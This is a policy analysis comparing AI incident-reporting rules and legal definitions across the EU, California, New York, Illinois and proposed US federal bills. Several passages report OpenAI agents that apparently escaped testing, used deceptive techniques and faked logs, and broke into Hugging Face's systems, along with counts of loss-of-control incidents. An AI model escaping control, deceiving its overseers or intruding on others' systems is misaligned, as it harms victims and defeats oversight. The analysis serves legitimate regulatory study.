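Assessing each incident separately can also hide a larger harm. At the peak of one episode, people used xAI's Grok to make about 6,700 sexualised images an hour without the subjects' consent. A single image might rank as moderate harm even though the whole episode was severe. The EU requires banks and other financial firms to group computer incidents that have the same root cause, but neither AI law has such a rule.

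Some thresholds are too vague and others too high. A developer applying the EU's category for fundamental rights would first have to work out which EU obligations protect those rights and what would infringe each one. SB 53's figures for catastrophic risk are much clearer, but a breach that caused documented psychological harm to 10,000 people could fall below them. The EU's rules for financial firms use intermediate thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients, a disruption of more than 24 hours or losses above €100,000.

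The last problem is that some harms have no clear beginning or end. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. OpenAI could not single out one day's conversations as an incident to report within 15 days. The researchers suggest monitoring the rate and alerting authorities if it rises abnormally, much as banks monitor losses from fraud. Developers would first have to agree on what to count.

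The study's evidence is limited. The researchers tested their own criteria on ten cases they chose themselves, and they criticised the two laws by comparing the texts with those criteria. They aimed to identify incidents that need international coordination, so some of the gaps may reflect SB 53's narrower purpose. Schwab and colleagues found similar gaps in their survey of twenty jurisdictions, but Josephine Schwab worked on both studies, so the two are not fully independent.

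The break-in was not among the study's ten cases, which makes it a useful further test. Under the study's criteria, a developer's loss of control is enough for immediate escalation, even without confirmed harm. But the case complicates the study's conclusion that developers usually see the warning signs first. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own evaluation, so victims also need a way to report. SB 53 lets members of the public report incidents, but the Office of Emergency Services is only required to review reports from developers.

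### How wording can weaken enforcement

When terms are unclear, companies and regulators can argue about what they mean before they reach the facts. SB 53 does not define "loss of control", "deceptive techniques" or "evaluation", although all three matter to the Hugging Face case. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares "critical safety incident" with the reportable incident in a 2022 US law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, a term that still had no settled definition four years later. Until a definition is settled, a developer has a reason to prefer the reading that lets it avoid reporting, because a report might lead to an investigation, while the penalty for misreading SB 53 is small for a large developer.

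A developer can also change its behaviour so that a definition doesn't apply. Under SB 53, it could describe a risky experiment as an evaluation of deception, or treat a long series of attacks as separate incidents that each caused less than $1 billion in damage. It could also monitor its models less closely, because the 15 days begin only when it discovers an incident. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, which is different from deliberately avoiding discovery. The risk is greatest for rules that depend on what a developer knows, because the developer decides how closely to monitor its models.

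Even honest reports may be impossible to compare. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Schwab and colleagues mention the UK AI Security Institute's count of 19 unsanctioned actions across ten evaluation runs. Readers cannot tell from these counts whose models behaved worst, because there is no agreed definition of a single incident. The attack on Hugging Face could count as one incident or as 700, one for each agent that took part.

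Official statistics will have the same problem. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised, aggregated yearly reports on critical safety incidents. If its officials keep to their view, these reports will leave out the Hugging Face break-in, even though it could count as a serious incident in the EU. A reader who compared the two totals might conclude that California's developers had a safer year than they did.

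### The case for broad terms

The usual defence of broad terms is that legislators can't foresee every accident. California's suit is good evidence for this. Neither nuisance law nor the Unfair Competition Law was written for AI, but Bonta could use both against conduct that state officials had placed outside SB 53's incident rules. If those laws had included a short list of AI harms, OpenAI's lawyers would probably be arguing that the list did not cover the break-in.

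In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) make a related case for flexibility in SB 53. They argue that AI changes so quickly that detailed early rules could entrench ineffective policies, and that the state should let developers design their own safety practices while public bodies check the results. But those checks depend on information, and the paper also concludes that California needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

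Broad terms work better in a lawsuit than in a reporting rule, because a judge can spend months hearing evidence from both sides on whether a practice was unfair, while an employee who finds a faked log needs to know whether to send a report this week. Suing afterwards is also a slow way to learn what happened. Bonta served a subpoena on 30 September, more than two months after OpenAI's announcement, and alleges that the company has still not provided detailed information about all the incidents it knows of.

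A reporting rule could combine specific triggers with a general one. Legislators could require a report whenever a model leaves its test environment and enters another organisation's computers, even if nobody is hurt, and add a general category for events of similar seriousness. The specific trigger would have quickly settled whether the Hugging Face incident had to be reported, and the general category could cover accidents that nobody has anticipated.

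Some in the industry support changing the law. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's, so a trigger of this kind would not apply to OpenAI alone.

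## Public understanding: what people take the terms to mean

State officials and reporters could consult SB 53's text when they disagreed about the Hugging Face break-in, but most people see legal terms for AI in headlines, campaigns or company announcements, without definitions. Citizens who misunderstand a term may trust a product too much or too little. Journalists and legislators may repeat a mistaken account of a bill, and legislators may vote based on one. Small developers may misjudge whether a law covers them.

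The fight over SB 1047 in 2024 is the best-documented case. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) lists four things opponents got wrong: how confident developers had to be that their models were safe, what perjury meant, which models needed a shutdown mechanism, and which developers the bill covered. Legislators had amended the bill eight times by 3 July 2024, so a true claim about it could become false after an amendment.

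### How much confidence the bill required

According to Lovely's *Lies and deception*, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) said that developers would have to "prove that their models can't possibly be used" for any of the listed dangers. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, written while the bill still exempted harmless models, used the word "guarantee".

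The claim about proof was plainly wrong after 5 June, when the bill adopted the "reasonable assurance" standard, which did not require certainty. Before that, a developer that wanted the exemption had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, as thezvi's comparison of the two texts in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* shows. This did not demand proof either, but a reader without legal training could easily have taken "exclude the possibility" literally. Lovely, who defends the bill, makes a smaller mistake in the other direction by writing that it "only ever" asked for reasonable assurance.

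In a letter to Senator Wiener on 2 August, a16z (2024) made the better argument that the bill never defined "reasonable assurance" and only specified what it did not mean. Later that month, legislators replaced the term with "reasonable care", a standard that courts have applied for centuries. Brookings thinks the exaggerated claims probably contributed to the change, and that it made the bill less rigorous on safety but more legally certain. This misreading therefore had some basis in the early wording, but advocates continued to repeat it after the wording had changed.

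### Perjury

The startup accelerator Y Combinator organised a letter claiming that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. The July version of the bill required a senior officer to certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury. But in California, people commit perjury only if they wilfully state something they know to be false, so an honest forecast that proved wrong would not have been a crime.

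On its website, a16z came closer to the bill's text, warning founders that misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the new agency could lead to jail, although that too would have required a deliberate lie. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* imagines an attacker who uses a model to write a convincing email posing as a plant's IT director, and suggests that the AI company might face a perjury investigation. This confuses a sworn statement about a model with what a stranger later does with the model.

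The critics still had a reasonable point about the certificate. An officer would have had to describe the "nature and magnitude" of the harms a model might cause, which is a matter of judgement. In its letter, a16z predicted that lawyers would tell startups to list every conceivable risk, which would make the certificates less informative. When legislators removed the exemption in June, they also removed a clause protecting good-faith errors about it. The general law of perjury still protected honest mistakes, but founders could no longer find that reassurance in the bill.

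The claim about jail came mainly from advocacy, but legislators still responded to it. The final text from the California Legislature requires an ordinary statement of compliance, and Brookings notes that the usual civil liability for lying to the government would have applied. Legislators addressed the same fear in SB 53 with amendments that, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, exempted statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

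### The shutdown duty

SB 1047 required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of a model. Opponents called this a "kill switch", and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that it would destroy open-source AI, because a developer can't switch off copies that other people have downloaded.

The wording was largely to blame for this reading. In early June, the duty extended only to computers under the control of the developer or of a computing cluster's operator. Legislators then rewrote the definition to simplify it. The July text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), defines a full shutdown as stopping "any of" the following:

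- the training of a covered model;
- a covered model;
- all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer.

The condition about control applied only to derivatives. An unmodified copy counted as a derivative, which suggests that downloaded copies were outside the duty. But such a copy was arguably still "a covered model", and that item was not limited to models the developer controlled. The words "any of" could also make the duty too narrow, since on a literal reading a developer needed only to be able to stop the training.

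The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), which proposed the new definition, assured readers that developers would need shutdown capabilities only for models "they themselves control" and that the open-source community could "rest easy". But the bill text at the end of its analysis contains the ambiguous definition. In August a16z pinpointed the gap, and legislators closed it by adding "controlled by a developer" to the second item and changing "any" to "all". Brookings likewise treats Li's claim as ambiguous rather than a clear misrepresentation.

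Open-source developers also had a reason to worry that was unrelated to shutdown. Brookings accepts that a jury might find it careless to release a dangerous model without restrictions, because people can remove the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50.

### Which developers the bill covered

Wiener said that the bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. In its August letter, a16z replied that the bill also applied to fine-tuning, whatever the cost. This was literally true of the July text, which counted a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3×10^25 operations, with no minimum in dollars. At 10^18 operations per dollar, roughly the price in 2024, that much computing would have cost about $30 million. The final text added a $10 million minimum. Neither version would have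 applied to the "budding coders" on whose behalf Li objected.

But a16z also claimed that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. It based this on the definition of "covered model derivative", which had no minimum for some kinds of modification. The duties, however, fell on a "developer", which the July text defined as someone who trained or fine-tuned a model above the thresholds. Readers had to combine the two definitions to see this. Small companies that had read an earlier version had more excuse for the mistake, because until June a developer was anyone who "creates, owns, or otherwise has responsibility for" an AI model, subject to a list of exceptions.

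The letter also uses the wrong threshold. To show how quickly the bill's coverage would expand, a16z counted at least three existing models above 3×10^25 operations. Their makers had trained those models from scratch, so the relevant threshold was 10^26, which none of them had reached.

Some of the disagreement was about the word "startup". Several companies in which a16z had invested had raised well over $100 million. If one of them spent that much on computing for a single model, it could be covered, however young it was. Brookings had small businesses in mind when it described startups as exempt. A legislator who heard only that the bill "applies to startups" could not have known which kind was meant.

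### Legislators, journalists and out-of-date texts

Members of Congress also misread the bill. *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply to House Democrats who opposed it, reports that they thought developers would have to follow testing guidance from the standards agency NIST that did not yet exist. It answers that the bill contained no such requirement and that NIST had published guidance in July. Both points are fair, but an earlier version of the bill, dated 5 June, did require developers to "implement all covered guidance", which included NIST's. The committee's amendments reduced this to a duty to consider the guidance.

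Legislators who join a debate late are especially likely to encounter old claims. Representative Zoe Lofgren wrote in an August letter (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024) that she rarely comments on state bills and had not expected this one to move quickly.

Journalists also have to deal with each side disputing the other's account. Wiener compared the fight to the gang rivalry in *West Side Story*, according to Fortune (2024). Quoting one side's claim and the other's denial is fair to both, but it doesn't tell readers which matches the bill. Similar mistakes also occur when the debate is calmer, as when KQED misread the evaluation exception in SB 53.

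Careless drafting made the bill harder to understand. The committee found that the June text required developers to "refrain" from releasing dangerous models, which arguably meant they only had to try. It also found that a developer could avoid most duties by copying its own model onto other hardware, because the copy counted as a "derivative". The July text still mentioned "hazardous capabilities" once, although legislators had deleted the definition two weeks earlier. These faults support a16z's complaint that developers couldn't rely on a plain reading of the bill, though they don't excuse the claim about jail.

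### Developers who have to classify themselves

*Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026) studied people who, unlike Brookings and a16z, usually have no lawyers or policy specialists to read legislation for them. The researchers built a web tool that asks users questions to place a system in the EU AI Act's categories, such as whether it is intended for a listed use and whether it profiles people. They watched 11 practitioners classify projects from their own work, then had 67 others use the tool alone.

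Schnitzer and colleagues studied 78 users at one company with more than 100,000 employees. Users had trouble interpreting legal definitions and working out what the Act covers, and clear explanations and practical examples helped. Staff at small firms may find this harder because they have fewer colleagues to ask. The study focused on these difficulties and what helped, so it doesn't establish how often practitioners get the answer wrong. Schnitzer and colleagues cite an earlier study by Hanif and colleagues, which gave early evidence that people without legal training could classify systems accurately with a decision tree, but that study used a draft of the Act.

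### When everyday meanings mislead

In ordinary English, something that is not high-risk is fairly safe, but in the EU, a system is outside the "high-risk" category if legislators did not put it on a list. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes the risk levels as the result of an abstract assessment that the legislator and the Commission made for whole classes of system. A product can therefore fall outside the category without anyone having examined it.

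*Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), a study of public opinion, compares AI that helps to mediate legal disputes, which is high-risk under the Act, with AI that gives people legal advice, which is not. Legal advice from a chatbot can still cause serious harm if, for example, a tenant follows bad advice and loses their home.

People also naturally read risk levels as a ranking in which each product has only one level. Schnitzer and colleagues point out that a system can be both "high-risk" and "limited-risk". Systems with transparency duties are commonly called "limited-risk", so a high-risk system that talks to people can fall into both groups. Specialists also disagree on the number of levels. Schnitzer and colleagues count four, while *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* counts three.

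The term "covered model" can mislead, because SB 1047 could have covered a harmless model. If a newspaper had accurately reported that a company had "a model covered by California's catastrophe law", many readers would probably have concluded that the model was dangerous.

AI companies also use their own labels. In the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI uses "High" for a capability that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" for one that could open unprecedented new routes. These are not legal classes, and OpenAI can revise them, while other companies can set their levels differently. The "High" rating that OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex for cybersecurity did not make it a "high-risk" system in the EU, and a "Critical" rating does not mean that a "critical safety incident" has happened.

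The labels can still have legal consequences if a large developer makes promises about "High" models in the framework it publishes under SB 53.

### Unlike rules under one name

"AI regulation" is ambiguous. The UK government called its 2023 policy a "pro-innovation approach to AI regulation", although it imposed no binding requirements. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, carries large fines. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* argues that using one name for both misleads the public and creates a false sense of safety. People who mistake voluntary guidelines for law may trust AI products more than they should. Governments may also let standards fall to the weakest that still count as "regulation".

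The argument is plausible, and it applies equally to "high-risk" or "frontier model" when two laws use the same term for different things. But the researchers interviewed regulators and independent experts, not members of the public, so they did not test whether people are misled.

### What experiments have tested

There is better evidence that words alone can change how people judge a system. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues ran two experiments with laypeople for *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021). In the first, 397 participants each saw one of ten terms, including "algorithm", "artificial intelligence", "computer program" and "robot". They rated how complex and controllable the thing sounded, among other properties, and judged whether it or a human would do better at various tasks.

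In the second experiment, 622 participants read short descriptions of decisions at work, including hiring, and rated how fair and trustworthy the decisions were. The descriptions came from an earlier study that used only the word "algorithm". In that study, people trusted the algorithm less than a human manager to hire and evaluate staff, but trusted the two about equally to assign and schedule work. Langer and colleagues changed the term to see whether the results depended on it.

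The researchers found that the term used for a system affected both how people perceived its properties, such as complexity, and how they evaluated it, including how much they trusted it. They conclude that a company or government could choose its terms strategically. The result is relevant to Colorado's decision to stop using the term "high-risk". But none of the ten terms tested was a legal category, and the first experiment had only about 40 people per term, too few to compare any two terms precisely. Participants also knew very little about the systems, so the term had more influence on them than it would on someone who had used the system.

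Surveys of public opinion leave the same gap. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) asked 960 people in the United States how generative AI fails, what risks this creates and who should deal with them. Participants described a wide range of risks but often overlooked harms from the way developers build the systems. The survey did not ask what "high-risk" or "frontier model" means in law.

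The claim that legal AI terms confuse citizens rests on argument and on single cases such as SB 1047. That case is good evidence that campaigners, legislators and reporters misread a bill, but it can't show how many voters did, or whether better terms would have helped. An experiment could test the claim fairly cheaply. Researchers could describe the same applicant-ranking tool to several groups, calling it "high-risk", "high-impact" or nothing at all, and ask each group whether a company may sell it, whether an outsider has checked it and whether they would trust its ranking.

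## How US states have aligned their terms with each other and with federal law

Legislators can prevent some of this confusion by using the same words for the same thing. California, New York and Illinois have come closest. All three now use "frontier model", "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident", with nearly identical definitions, because New York and Illinois copied California's. They have also prepared for a federal law by letting developers meet some state duties through a federal standard.

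### New York's rewrite

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 was closer to California's vetoed SB 1047 than to SB 53. It combined the usual threshold of 10^26 operations with a cost test, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, and Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes a second cost test for developers. It also banned the release of some dangerous models, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. Governor Hochul negotiated amendments that replaced all of these provisions.

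| Rule | As passed in 2025 | As amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in compute costs; also some distilled models costing over $5 million | More than 10^26 operations, whatever the cost |
| Developers with the most duties | Over $100 million spent in total on compute for frontier models | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous year |
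| Harm to prevent | "Critical harm": 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | "Catastrophic risk": more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban; large developers publish a safety framework and must follow it |

The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats most of SB 53's definitions word for word. Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, points out that the amended text also has a looser test of causation than the old version. The old version required harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did, while the new one only requires that a model contribute materially to the harm.

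The amendments extended the act to some developers and reduced its duties for others. The original act did not cover Model B, the hypothetical model that took 2×10^26 operations and $60 million to train, because it cost too little. The amended act does, so its developer must publish transparency reports and report incidents. A company with revenue of $200 million that had spent $150 million training a frontier model would have had all the original act's duties, but now has only the lighter ones.

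### What the three states still do differently

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the state Senate passed it, follows California's definitions almost as closely as New York's act does. The duties attached to those definitions vary more between the states than the definitions themselves.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after confirming it or having good reason to believe it happened | 72 hours after having good reason to believe it happened |
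| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |

New York also limits its act to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and exempts academic research at its universities.

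In July 2026, DLA Piper (2026) described these laws as an "emerging de facto national standard", while Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, described them as an "emerging patchwork". DLA Piper was writing about transparency, and a document published for one state can be read anywhere. Levi and colleagues also considered other duties, such as the new audit requirement.

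Copying also spreads mistakes. New York's fine of $1,000 a day for failing to register applies to anyone who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model", a term the act never defines. The Illinois text uses the same phrase without defining it. A court would probably take it to mean a frontier model made by a large frontier developer, so the omission may have no practical effect.

The gaps in SB 53's definitions matter more. Its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out cyberattacks that a human supervises, and New York's and Illinois's definitions now leave them out too. If California's officials were right that the Hugging Face break-in fell outside SB 53's incident rules, a similar break-in next year would probably fall outside all three laws.

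### How an interoperability clause works

SB 53, in the text published by AGORA, has a clause that could let a developer report incidents under federal rules instead of California's. It works in four steps:

1. The Office of Emergency Services designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The document's rules for reporting critical safety incidents must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.
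2. A developer that wants to use the federal standard declares this to the Office.
3. From then on, the developer counts as complying with California's reporting rules to the extent that it meets the federal standard.
4. If the developer fails to meet the federal standard, it violates California law.

The arrangement lasts until the developer withdraws its declaration or the Office revokes the designation, which it must do if the federal document no longer qualifies.

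Step 4 can make voluntary guidance binding. A federal guidance document might carry no penalty of its own, but a developer that chose to rely on it in California would break state law by not following it.

New York's clause is almost the same, except that the developer must send the state a copy of each federal report when filing it. California has no such requirement, so if every developer used California's clause, the state's Office of Emergency Services could stop receiving incident reports unless federal officials passed them on.

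The Illinois clause covers more, but its conditions are harder to meet. A developer that relies on a designated federal standard counts as complying with the whole act, not only its incident rules, to the extent that it meets the standard. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* calls the Illinois approach broader because it extends to safety frameworks and audits. But Wilson Sonsini notes that the federal standard must also match Illinois on risk assessment and independent audits. Because the standard must meet every condition, a federal law that dealt only with incident reports would qualify in California and New York but not in Illinois.

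Suppose Congress required developers to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours, without requiring audits, and California and New York designated that law. A developer that has chosen the federal standard then loses control of a frontier model, and someone dies. It sends one report to the federal government and a copy to New York, but must also report separately to two authorities in Illinois. If the developer takes 60 hours to file the federal report, it has broken California's law, even though California's deadline is normally 15 days. Developers would need to weigh that risk against the paperwork they would save by choosing the federal standard.

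The clauses have had little to apply to so far because Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI. Under the Illinois act, the state's agency "shall" designate at least one federal document, whether or not a suitable one exists.

States also had a defensive reason to include these clauses. A court may set aside a state law that it finds conflicts with federal law, even if Congress has not expressly displaced state law. Lawyers call this implied preemption. Morrison Foerster argues that the clauses make it less likely by giving state officials a way to remove the conflict. The clauses would not help if Congress expressly displaced the state laws.

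All three clauses recognise only federal standards. A separate Illinois bill would go further by accepting a safety protocol from a developer that agrees to be bound by safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which covers codes of practice.

### California's yearly review of its definitions

SB 53 added section 22757.14 to California's Business and Professions Code. Under this section, the state's Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to change what counts as a frontier model, which companies count as frontier developers and which of those count as large. The department must consider thresholds in international standards and federal rules. If a federal law or regulation defines one of the terms, the department must align its recommendation with that definition as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow.

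The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The department does not appear to have published them by early December 2026.

Even a prompt and thorough report would have limited effect. An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Legislators removed that power, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, so only they can now change a definition. The review also doesn't have to cover "catastrophic risk" or "critical safety incident", although the Hugging Face case depended on those two terms. The review is designed to keep the law applied to the right companies, and does little about what those companies must report.

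The instruction to follow federal definitions could also have the unwelcome effect of narrowing SB 53's coverage. If a federal agency raised its compute threshold to 10^27 operations, California's department would have to recommend the same figure unless it concluded that models trained with between 10^26 and 10^27 operations still posed the kind of risk SB 53 was meant to address. The department would then have to judge how dangerous those models are, even though the review is about their size.

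### The federal bills

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have tried two ways of defining what states may not regulate. Their June 2026 discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, distinguished between developing a model and deploying it. It would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", as quoted in The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. States could still have regulated models at deployment or afterwards.

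This boundary would have divided SB 53's requirements, because a large developer's safety framework deals partly with unreleased models, while its transparency report is due when it releases one. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded only that the draft "could" preempt the three states' frontier laws. Industry, civil society and labor groups all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

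In July the two sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which defines the state laws it would displace by subject: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. Its preemption clause has no three-year limit. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would still let states enforce general laws that do not target AI developers, so California could continue a suit like the one it brought against OpenAI in November. State whistleblower protections would probably survive too, because the clause concerns what developers disclose rather than what their employees do. According to Lori Trahan's office, state attorneys general could opt in to receive federal reports and sue over violations.

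The bill's duties and its limits on states use different terms. The duties apply to developers of frontier models, which are trained with more than 10^26 operations. The limits protect any "artificial intelligence developer", which includes anyone who trains or owns an AI model of any size. The developer of a model trained with 4×10^25 operations would have no duties under the bill, and no state could make that developer publish how it manages catastrophic risk. In the three listed subjects, California could not pass the further legislation on smaller models anticipated in SB 53's findings. The gap would widen if the Department of Commerce used its power to raise the federal compute threshold.

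Another problem is the word "new". The bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers. California could argue that SB 53's obligations are not new, since they took effect in January 2026. But the word "enforce" suggests that the bill also covers existing laws, as does the sponsors' summary, which names the three state laws as targets. Congress could resolve the ambiguity by deleting "new".

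The bill was still in committee on 9 September 2026, according to LegiScan.

### Can anyone judge "substantially equivalent"?

None of the three states defines "substantially equivalent". The FRONTIER Act is a good test of the phrase because it borrows the states' terms and changes some of their definitions. If Congress passed the bill without the clause displacing state laws, state officials would have to make this comparison:

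| | The three state laws | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Theft or alteration of model weights | An incident only if it causes death or injury | Always an incident |
| Loss of control of a model | An incident only if it causes death or injury | Always an incident |
| Help with weapons | "Expert-level" help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Help that is "not publicly available" with one of those weapons or a cyber weapon |
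| Compute that counts towards the threshold | Original training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other "material" modifications | The same, but with other "substantial" modifications |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |

In the first two rows, the federal definition is stricter because it covers everything the state definition does and more. Under it, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face break-in as a loss of control, regardless of deception or the size of the damage.

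The federal wording on weapons is broader than the states' because it adds cyber weapons and drops the requirement that the help be expert-level. It may be narrower in how it treats help that is already public. The state laws exclude public information only if it comes from a source other than a foundation model, so a developer can't excuse its model by showing that a rival's chatbot already gives anyone the same expert-level instructions for making a nerve agent. The federal bill has the same exclusion, but its main test has no such limit, and a developer could argue that help from a public chatbot is "publicly available". SB 1047 had a similar problem in June 2024, when each exempt model became part of the baseline for the next.

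The difference over modifications may matter in practice. The FRONTIER Act defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature. On a literal reading, extra training that is neither fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning, and that doesn't change deployment, might count towards California's total but not the federal one.

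Deadlines are easy to compare, but the result can differ by state. A federal deadline of seven days would be stricter than California's but more lenient than New York's and Illinois's. Agencies in the three states could therefore correctly reach different conclusions about whether the same federal law qualifies.

The comparison with a federal standard would be hardest for Illinois, whose clause requires that standard to include audits of incident reporting. But the Illinois act's own audit covers its section on frameworks and transparency, while the duty to report incidents is in another section. A federal law that copied the Illinois audit might therefore not satisfy the clause. The FRONTIER Act's audit, which checks whether a developer follows its own framework, may fall short for the same reason. The Illinois act and the federal bill also define their upper tiers differently, so a company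 with $800 million in yearly revenue and $600 million in AI spending over three years would need an audit in Illinois but not under the federal bill.

Officials can still apply the phrase sensibly if they compare the laws' results instead of their wording. They could take a set of past and hypothetical incidents, decide which ones a developer would have to report under each law, and treat the federal law as equivalent if it requires reports of all the important ones. This would reveal the chatbot problem, which is easy to overlook because the two definitions look so similar. It would also give developers a published explanation, which none of the clauses requires.

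### One national definition or several state ones

The sponsors of the federal bills want a single standard. When they released the June draft, Representative Erin Houchin warned against "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*). This exaggerates the present problem for frontier models, since only three states have laws on them and the definitions in those laws barely differ.

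A better argument is that the definitions may diverge, because each state updates them in its own way. For example, New York's regulators can make rules on how the act works, while Illinois's agency will start recommending updates in 2029. One amendment to a single federal definition would change the rule everywhere.

When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act in July, he argued for state action on the grounds that Congress and the president ought to pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to, according to Capitol News Illinois. The federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, supports the view that state laws are useful even to those who want a national one. Its definition of catastrophic risk mostly matches SB 53's, and its audit rules closely resemble those in the Illinois bill, including the ban on financial ties between auditor and developer. Illinois's legislature had passed that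 bill in May, two months before the FRONTIER Act appeared.

States that copy one another's definitions are testing different duties, such as a 15-day deadline against a 72-hour one, or a yearly audit against none. They are not testing different definitions, so the usual claim that states are laboratories fits less well here, and an error in the original definition will affect them all. Even the effects of the different duties will be hard to compare, because the same few companies operate in all three states. If an audit for Illinois leads a developer to improve its security, customers in California will benefit too, and the difference between the states won't appear in the data.

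This suggests treating definitions and duties separately. Neither developers nor the public gain much from having several meanings of "frontier model", so Congress could set the shared definitions and let states add duties to them. The FRONTIER Act would do nearly the opposite, removing states' power to try different duties in its three subjects and defining familiar terms in ways that no state has adopted.

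## International attempts at a shared vocabulary

New York and Illinois copied California's definitions. National governments have done something similar for the most basic term, "AI system", but not for the terms that determine which developers and products a law covers.

### The OECD's definition and its copies

In November 2023 the OECD's member countries approved a revised definition of an AI system. It covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs, whether their objectives are explicit or implicit. The outputs can be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and they can influence physical or virtual environments. Under the definition, systems differ in their autonomy and in how far they adapt after deployment. The definition is broad enough to include older programs that apply rules written by human experts.

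| Text | Term defined | How the wording compares with the OECD's |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | AI system | Nearly the same, but autonomy is part of the test itself |
| Council of Europe convention on AI and human rights (2024) | AI system | Almost word for word |
| US National AI Initiative Act (2020) | Artificial intelligence | Older wording: "human-defined objectives", and no "content" among the outputs |
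| NIST's AI risk management framework (2023) | AI system | "Engineered or machine-based", with "a given set of objectives" |
| California SB 53 (2025) | AI **model** | Combines NIST's opening words with the OECD's later ones, and leaves out the examples of outputs |

Sun and colleagues explain why these texts are so similar. The OECD based its first definition, from 2019, on a standard textbook by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. NIST and the EU then adapted the OECD's wording. The OECD revised its definition in 2023, partly to fit the AI Act that the EU was still negotiating.

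The wording reached California through a deliberate attempt to harmonise definitions. In spring 2024 the state's legislators were considering dozens of AI bills, and state law had no definition of AI. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of SB 1047, sets out the OECD, EU and NIST definitions and merges them into one for California. It cites OECD experts, who argue that a definition shared by all governments "allows for interoperability across jurisdictions".

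The committee wrote its definition for "artificial intelligence". California's legislators adopted the international wording, with some changes, to define an "artificial intelligence model" in SB 1047 and again in SB 53. The text published by AGORA defines a model as "an engineered or machine-based system", whereas the EU treats a model as one component of a system.

Other parts of SB 53 use "model" in the narrower sense. For example, the act deals separately with harm that a frontier model causes "in combination with other software", which would make little sense if the model already included that software.

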